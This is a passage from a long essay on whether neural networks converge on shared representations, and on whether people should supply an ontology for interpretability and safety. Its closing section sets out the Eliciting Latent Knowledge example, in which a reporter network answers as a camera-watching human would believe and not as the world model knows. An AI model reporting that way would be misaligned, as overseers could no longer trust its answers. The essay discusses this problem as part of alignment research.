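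They gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations work. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. A bias toward simple functions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks, narrows the choice further.

They also proved that certain networks converge in an idealised world. Each event in this world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same one. Suppose a contrastive network learns how much more often two observations a and b occur close together in time than they would by chance:

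f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant

The right side is the same for pictures and sentences because both correspond one to one with events, so both networks learn the same table of similarities. But rotating all of a network's vectors leaves every f(a)·f(b) unchanged, so even perfect convergence of this kind would give no reason to describe a disc by its size and brightness rather than by mixtures of the two.

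Different kinds of observation don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that a sentence can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect specialised systems to find shortcuts, and suggest that researchers' preference for human-like systems may cause some of the convergence.

### Corrections for width and depth

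Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. One of the measures they examined, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the full tables of similarities between inputs. Wide networks can score highly on CKA even if their activations are unrelated. For Gaussian noise with as many activations per input as there are inputs, the expected score is about 0.5. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks, which have more pairs, can score higher by chance.

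Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffled captions usually produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

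*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that the comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. Agreement on these links also rose with model capability, and the trend flattened only when the distances also had to match. However, this measure is still partly local, because the shortest set of links always joins every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set. The strict distance tests are also very demanding, since at their middle setting a link counts for almost nothing if its lengths in the two models differ by 10%.

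Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

### Fine and coarse agreement

Another weakness is that the score can depend on the number of images. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so both models can pick the same ones. Among millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

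Some drop is expected, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are far more similar than the ten nearest out of 1,024. The score also stayed far above chance. But pairs of models trained on the same type of data stayed in agreement as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Vision and language models still agreed when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items. More capable language models and more detailed captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

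These results are much better evidence that models share broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, than that they share an ontology of poses, makes and textures. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse, because with so few pictures even nearest neighbours often share only a category.

### Translation without paired examples

Networks trained on the same type of data can have much more similar representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between models that each turn a whole text into one vector. Their translator, vec2vec, was trained on vectors from both models, but never on both models' vectors for the same text. It learned to produce vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from the target model's. It was also trained to recover each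 original vector after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

This translation could not work for a round Gaussian cloud, like the one formed by the disc's size and brightness, because rotating the cloud would leave its shape unchanged, and nothing would distinguish the correct translation from a rotated one. The clouds of text vectors must therefore have irregular shapes that match between models. For one pair of models, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 candidates 99% of the time, although the two models' original vectors were almost unrelated. Some other pairs were easier because their vectors already matched without translation.

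The translators, which were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, also worked well on tweets for most model pairs. Many did much worse on medical records, where one ranked the correct vector first only 1% of the time. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and type of data. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence that separately trained models have similar geometry, but they don't show that the geometry comes from the world rather than from the way people write.

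### Shared data and shared inductive biases

Critics of the platonic hypothesis offer a simpler explanation for such agreement. The networks learn from photographs, captions and web pages, which all record what people chose to notice, at a scale people can see. Most of the networks also have similar designs. They could therefore converge without having found a structure that every learner would find.

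Two models trained on the same data might agree only because both learned that data's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different types of data is harder to explain this way, which is why researchers care so much about comparing vision with language, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). But Alexei Efros, a co-author of Koepke and colleagues' paper, told the magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

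*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had an average similarity, measured by CKA, of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes representations more different and that the remaining similarity comes from architecture and the statistics of the data. These numbers support the first conclusion for this measure, but not the second, because training could remove similarities due to architecture while adding new ones due to the world.

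*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a correlation between activations doesn't show what they represent. It recommends examining how the system uses a representation in its tasks. Linear probes have the same problem, because they can find quantities that a network never uses.

### Pluralism

Pluralists hold that many ontologies are good, though not all, and that the best one depends on the learner's purpose and scale. Someone heating a room needs to know its temperature and would gain nothing from a list of the velocities of its air molecules, of which each litre contains about 2.5 × 10²². But someone studying how a single molecule bounces off a surface needs that molecule's velocity, which can't be worked out from the temperature. Both descriptions are accurate, and physics explains how they are related, but neither can replace the other.

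Temperature doesn't cover every large-scale purpose either. Just after a valve releases a jet of gas into an empty chamber, no single temperature describes the whole chamber. An engineer then needs pressures, densities and velocities that vary from place to place. A single ontology that served everyone would have to include all these descriptions, along with rules for when to use each.

Koepke and colleagues describe their results in similar terms, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick perceives gradients of heat and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds overlap only partly. On this view, vision and language models agree on broad categories because their worlds overlap there.

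Natural latents are compatible with this position because their definition starts with a choice of observations, and a different choice can give a different latent. Temperature is a natural latent over distant regions of a gas, but not over two molecules that have just collided, because they share information beyond the temperature. A realist can reply that once we fix the observations, the world determines whether a natural latent exists and what information it contains. The full catalogue of natural latents across all choices of observations would then be independent of any observer. A pluralist can accept this and still deny that the catalogue gives a learner one preferred ontology, because no learner could use all of it.

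So the two sides can agree about the gas, but they disagree about how much of the catalogue capable learners would share if their senses, abilities and goals differed.

### What would separate the positions

To test this, researchers would first have to define what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that some standards make agreement almost automatic. For example, if a network's vectors for 1,024 inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least 1,024 activations, a linear map can turn them into any other set of 1,024 vectors. But requiring identical distances between vectors would make nearly all models disagree. Researchers would need to choose the standard in advance and test the map between networks on new inputs.

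Researchers could then train networks on data that people did not select or describe, such as radar, sound and touch recordings of the same places. The platonic hypothesis predicts that as the networks become more capable, their fine-grained agreement about whatever the sensors have in common will grow, even in collections of millions of examples. Pluralists would expect agreement to level off at broad categories, or to depend on whether the networks have similar tasks. Researchers would also have to vary the architecture and the loss function separately from the data to rule out shared quirks.

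Systems that act would provide a sharper test of the pluralist claim about purposes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. In a simulated gas, for example, researchers could calculate the approximate natural latents, then train one agent to heat the box, another to steer single molecules and a third to do both. If all three agents represented temperature and used it in their predictions, that would be due to the environment, whatever the agents' purposes. If only the two that controlled heat did so, the use of temperature would depend on purpose.

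Even a clear result for temperature would concern only one quantity. Evidence that the world has a preferred factorization would also require the agents to keep the same quantities separate when mixtures of them would work equally well. A standard that treats rotated representations as identical could not distinguish the separate quantities from their mixtures.

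## Whether people should supply the ontology

Even if the world has a preferred ontology, designers have to decide how a system will get it. For a network that predicts orbits, they could write the ontology by hand, with variables for position, velocity and force. They could have a general network learn it from a very large number of orbits. They could guess a constraint, such as a short context or a penalty on links, and adjust it after inspecting the result. Or they could study orbits and trained networks until they had evidence for every part of the ontology, and only then build it in. The commenter's last suggestion, that people should work out the right ontology and then supply it, is close to what Wentworth's post recommends.

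### A map of New York

Wentworth wrote the post as a dialogue with two invented researchers. One wants to train networks shaped like decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Wentworth replies that people already tried this with random forests, which combine many such trees. Random forests were popular in the 2000s, but nobody could simply read off what their parts represented, and they performed poorly by today's standards. The other researcher proposes an L1 penalty on activations, then adds a clustering step and a second penalty on weights. Wentworth agrees that the world contains a lot of sparsity, but objects that this is no evidence for an L1 penalty specifically, for that clustering method, or for making that architecture's activations sparse.

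He compares such proposals to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or at another map. If the map is wrong, adjusting it without looking won't make it right. He also thinks a failed guess teaches very little, because the network comes out as a mess and the researcher can tell only that the guess was wrong, not where.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can detect partial success. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination is right. If a researcher can only test whether all 20 are right, the search takes about 524,000 attempts on average. If each right choice makes the network a little more readable, whatever the other choices are, the researcher can change one choice at a time and needs at most 21 attempts.

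leogao, an author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied that partial success is visible. SAEs embody a crude guess, that the true features are rarely active. This guess can't determine the ontology, and too much sparsity does harm. But leogao thinks SAE features are closer to the true ontology than single neurons are, which would be surprising if a guess had to be almost entirely right before it helped. SAEs could have found nothing but meaningless sparse patterns. Weight-sparse transformers add the guess that features interact sparsely, and some circuits that used to need a tangle of SAE features became simple. leogao recommends adding constraints slowly and checking whether each one makes the model more readable.

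Wentworth answered that his post was an old draft and not a response to that paper. Another commenter had not tried penalizing the number of nonzero weights because it didn't fit their picture of how networks compute. They said the results might be better than they had predicted.

The experiments support leogao's view that a wrong guess can teach something. They give less support to the claim that greater readability means being closer to the truth. An SAE can become sparser by making "short" an exception to "starts with S", and SAEs trained on a random network also had items with plausible labels. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post, reports a similar problem for circuits. The pruning step that reduces a model to a circuit can reach a low loss even on a nonsense task, and a node can play a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full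 model. A researcher who kept every change that made circuits smaller could therefore move away from the model's real variables. Iteration needs a second test, such as whether altering a variable changes the full model's output as predicted.

### Flexibility and legibility

A third commenter argued that deep learning works because it lets a network develop almost any internal ontology, so nothing guarantees that the result will be simple in human terms. Designers can favor something more readable, such as sparsity or short programs, but the commenter said that doing so weakly leaves the network nearly as messy as before, while doing so strongly makes it far less capable. The commenter's example was weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. leogao called that figure pessimistic, because the researchers had not tried hard to make training efficient, and argued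 that a readable model would be very valuable for research even if it were 100 times behind the best ones.

According to the commenter, a constraint reduces performance only if it keeps the network from the true ontology, and a correct constraint could improve performance by narrowing the search. So performance could be an imperfect test of a guessed ontology. It is imperfect because a correct ontology can take a lot of computation to use, like the exact rule for cells in the Game of Life, and a correct constraint can make training harder. leogao also doubts that fully understanding a language model would make the next one much more efficient to train, because efficiency may depend on a different level of description.

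Ruthenis, an agent-foundations researcher, is trying to avoid the trade-off in a project called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. The plan is to define mathematically what a well-structured world model is, then find an algorithm that turns data into one. People would set the standard for a good ontology, and the algorithm would find the variables. The definition is the hardest step, and the project still lacks a practical algorithm. A critic objected that until AI can automate AI research, people would achieve much more by putting the same work into scaling ordinary models.

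### Units that nobody predicted

Another participant in the exchange had spent months building a DNA language model that people could interpret. Its activations had to be nonnegative and have a fixed overall length, but the loss included no sparsity penalty. Many neurons corresponded to recognisable biological concepts, but the builder could not have guessed those concepts beforehand.

For example, CRP and FNR are proteins that bind to DNA at sites with characteristic patterns of 22 base pairs. The model had groups of neurons, each active at one position within a pattern, rather than the one neuron per pattern that its builder had hoped for. A linear probe trained to detect "CRP site" might well have succeeded, which would have wrongly suggested that the model used that variable.

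The most helpful tool was the Gram matrix, a table of similarities between the activations at every pair of positions in a sequence:

Gᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

Here hᵢ is the activation vector at position i, minus the average. Rotating all the activations leaves the table unchanged, so the table doesn't depend on assuming that any particular axes are meaningful, but it also can't show which axes the model uses.

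*Weird Features in Protein LLMs* applies this tool to ESM-C, a protein model with 300 million weights. In proteins made of long alpha helices, a common spiral structure, the table has diagonal stripes that repeat every seven amino acids. The post concludes that the model represents a helix by this repeating pattern rather than by a single direction that means "helix". An SAE can split the pattern into several items, and a researcher would have to find all of them to see it. But the stripes could also come from the input. A model that gave every distinct run of six amino acids its own random vector would show a stripe for any protein that contains the same segment twice, even if it had learned nothing about proteins.

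The DNA builder takes this experience as support for Wentworth, since the useful feedback came from a tool that didn't assume the answer. The experience also gives some support for building in prior knowledge. DNA has two complementary strands, so the sequence on one determines the sequence on the other. Models designed around this symmetry trained far faster than models without it. The designers knew about the symmetry from biology, and the builder doubts that sparse activations or the Gram matrix would have revealed it.

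### Cyc

The largest attempt to write an ontology by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote common-sense facts and rules in formal logic. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years, Cyc had about 24.5 million facts and rules. The team gave up on making them all consistent and divided them into "microtheories", each of which only had to be internally consistent.

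In a well-known story about Cyc, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but its object for Fred while shaving included the razor, so the program produced a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. The rule was reasonable, but the object's boundary was in the wrong place. Engineers could see and repair the fault, which is the main advantage of a written ontology, but they had to find such cases one at a time.

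Cyc had some specialised commercial uses, but it never came close to the general competence of today's language models. This is strong evidence that writing common sense by hand is slow. It is weaker evidence about supplied variables in general, because Cyc also relied on handwritten logical rules and could learn little from raw data.

A written ontology can also be harder to understand than it looks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a probabilistic model with a node named "sprinkler". The name makes people think they know what the node means, but the calculations would be the same if it were named "hose". The node's meaning depends on how it connects to observations, which the name doesn't establish.

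### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building in their own knowledge. This knowledge helps at first, but methods that use more computation eventually do better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends building in only general methods of search and learning, not simplified accounts of things such as space, objects and symmetries.

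MuZero provides a fairly clean test. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the exact rules of chess and Go, while MuZero planned with a model it had learned. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and slightly exceeded it at Go, so supplying the true rules brought no lasting advantage in play, though these games allow almost unlimited practice. Sutton's chess example is less clean because Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied on enormous searches but evaluated positions using thousands of patterns people had chosen.

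Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolutional networks, a celebrated success of learning, also contain human knowledge, because people chose to share weights across the image. Later results partly favour Sutton. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared convolutional networks with transformers that assume much less about images. The transformers did worse when trained on about 1.3 million images but better when trained on about 300 million. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling had already argued in reply to Sutton that designers need to build in more assumptions where data is scarce. Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern with object slots.

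Sutton's argument from the history of chess programs is about performance. It gives no reason against choosing a model that performs worse but has known variables, if the designer wants to inspect or correct it.

### Laws from a list of terms

Physics is a good place to compare the policies because people already know the right laws. Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, combines supplied variables with learned relations. The user records some variables over time, estimates how fast each one is changing, and lists terms that might appear in the law. SINDy then fits

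dx/dt = ξ₁θ₁(x) + ξ₂θ₂(x) + …

where the θ are the listed terms and the ξ are coefficients. It repeatedly sets small coefficients to zero and fits the rest again.

The Lorenz system obeys

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

If the list contains every product of at most two variables, there are 10 terms for each equation and 30 coefficients in all. Only seven are nonzero, and SINDy recovered them from noisy data.

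SINDy doesn't choose the variables. If a user recorded u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2 instead of x and y, the same system would need 11 nonzero coefficients. A user who tried both sets of variables could prefer the original because its equations are sparser, but someone has to propose the sets to compare.

The list of candidate terms matters as much. A pendulum's acceleration is proportional to −sin θ, where θ is its angle from hanging straight down. If the list contains only powers of θ, the best sparse formula for sin θ is roughly θ − θ³/6. At half a radian, both are about 0.479. When the pendulum points straight up, sin θ is 0 but the formula gives −2.03, so it predicts a large acceleration where there is none. For an orbit, the list would need a term such as x/r³, and a user who includes that has nearly written down Newton's law of gravity.

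An earlier claim to have avoided such assumptions did not hold up. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) evolved formulas to fit the motion of pendulums and other devices, and reported finding conservation laws without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) showed that the method's scoring of formulas already incorporated Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations of motion.

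Besides the laws of motion, the graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation had a built-in assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained it on 30 years of real data about the sun, planets and major moons, without giving it any masses or the gravitational constant. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which did not recover the law, had neither the laws of motion nor this assumption built in. The two experiments used different data, so comparing them doesn't show how much each assumption helped.

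The researchers already knew the laws in these cases. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a similar method on dark matter simulations and found a new formula. They trained a graph network with sparse messages, then searched for short formulas that matched its parts. The new formula uses the mass around a clump of dark matter to predict how concentrated the clump is, and it predicted unfamiliar data better than the network it came from. This is good evidence that a rough constraint can lead to something people didn't know, although the researchers had supplied the clumps as entities.

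AI-Newton, a system that Fang, Jian and colleagues described in 2025, also searches for concepts. It starts with coordinates, times and the settings of 46 simulated mechanics experiments, but without the concepts of mass, force or energy. It proposes new quantities and keeps those that allow simpler or more general laws. It rediscovered Newton's second law, conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Its designers chose how it could combine quantities and what counted as general, so they supplied a method for finding an ontology rather than the ontology itself. Classical mechanics suits this method unusually well, because a few quantities explain all 46 experiments.

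### Named concepts, discovered concepts and a residual

A designer can also supply some variables and let the network learn others. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict concepts that people had labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then to predict the species from those concepts alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it, which may change the predicted species.

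The bottleneck loses any information that isn't on the list, unless the network encodes it in the concept scores. Suppose a network outputs 0.91 for "yellow wings" on birds with short beaks and 0.93 on birds with long ones. Both scores mean "probably yellow", but the next stage can use the difference to infer beak length. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) examined this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Rounding every score to yes or no removes these small differences, but may make the species predictions worse.

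Hybrid designs give the missing information its own place. They write the network's state h as

h = Σ aᵢcᵢ + Σ bⱼdⱼ + r

where the cᵢ are directions for named concepts, the dⱼ are directions the network discovers, aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths, and r is a residual that holds everything else. The company Guide Labs built a language model of this kind, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's own report, states that its method improved with scale over a thousandfold range of computation, and that representations became more disentangled and closer to human concepts as the models grew. If others confirm this, it would count against the trade-off between flexibility and legibility. But the training itself rewards agreement with labelled concepts, so that agreement is weak evidence that the network would have used them anyway.

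A small residual can still decide what the model does. Suppose a robot chooses between "go" and "wait" by adding up scores:

| Source of score | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Discovered concepts | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 8.1 | 8.3 |

The residual contributes 3% of the total score but reverses the decision. Reporting that the named and discovered concepts account for 97% of the output would be accurate but would leave out the reason the robot waited. Researchers can test for this by removing the residual and counting how many decisions change, especially in the rare situations that matter most. They also have to check the discovered concepts, which nobody has labelled in advance.

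In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. If the model computes its output directly from the sum above, each term does affect the output, and researchers can measure by how much. The harder problem is that the layers before the sum might compute with quite different variables and convert the result into named concepts only at the end.

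One participant in the exchange about Wentworth's post proposed supplying the ontology through the data instead. Designers would sort training examples into topics, using categories learned from what people ask a model. Each example would train only a shared core and the components for its topics. Designers would therefore choose where the model stores knowledge, but training would still determine the variables inside each component.

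### World models that people can check

Some purposes require a readable ontology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It combines a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The system itself can remain unreadable, but a rule such as "don't injure anyone" can only be stated if the world model contains people and injuries, or variables from which someone can define them.

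Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned black-box simulator ranks low. A system that learns to generate causal models ranks higher, and people test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Causal models that experts have audited completely rank higher still, followed by models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Machine learning can help produce the audited models, for example by writing them as programs, but people still have to understand the result.

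A readable model may be too coarse. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that abstraction can make specifications easier to state and proofs easier to find, but makes the model less accurate. For example, suppose a robot moves forward between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per step, and the model records only which one-metre square it is in. From any square, the robot may stay or advance by one. A sound model must allow both, so after ten steps it allows any square from the first to the eleventh. The real robot, if it started in the first square, must be in the fifth, sixth or seventh. We can use the model to prove that the robot hasn't hit an obstacle 12 metres from its starting point, but not that it has left the first square.

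People are harder to model than robots. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but the longer the list, the less the system can do. A self-driving car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did would barely move on a busy street.

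A broader objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

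Their other reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That isn't enough, because the accurate model might exist only in the AI's own variables, and a danger might depend on a distinction that people have no word for. One of their proposed forms of specification would be written in logic but use neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states, so training would determine much of what the words people chose mean.

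### Translation between ontologies

If the accurate model is unreadable and the readable one is too coarse, designers could keep the learned model and translate from it into human concepts. Alignment researchers call the problem of finding those concepts inside a learned ontology "ontology identification". Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of another's, but it doesn't provide a way to find that function in a trained network.

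The obvious method, training a translator on questions that people can answer, can fail for reasons that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The AI's world model predicts what will happen to the diamond, and a second network, the reporter, reads that model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

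Two different reporters would do equally well in training. An honest translator looks up what the world model represents about the diamond and states it in human terms. An imitator works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They agree whenever the camera gives a true picture, so more examples of that kind can't separate them. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the honest translator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the imitator answers yes. If the training data includes a case in which the camera image misled the people who wrote the answers, training on their wrong answer favours the imitator.

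A preference for simple reporters might help select the honest translator, which doesn't have to model a person's reasoning. But if the world model's variables are far from human ones, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to know how complex a correct interpretation of a network has to be. If it is simple, simplicity can guide the search for it, but if it is very complex, it becomes hard to tell whether the structure it describes is really in the network.

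A concept in the specification may also have no exact counterpart in the learned model. Suppose the specification says that a chamber's temperature must stay below 50 °C, and the learned model tracks the gas region by region. Just after a valve releases hot gas, the average could be 20 °C while the gas near one wall is at 80 °C. The rule would be met if the translator reports the average, but broken if it reports the maximum. Nothing in the learned model determines which is right, because that depends on whether the rule is meant to protect a sensor on that wall or to limit the total heat. Someone who knows the rule's purpose has to decide, and they may only discover the ambiguity when the learned model includes a distinction that whoever wrote the rule never considered.
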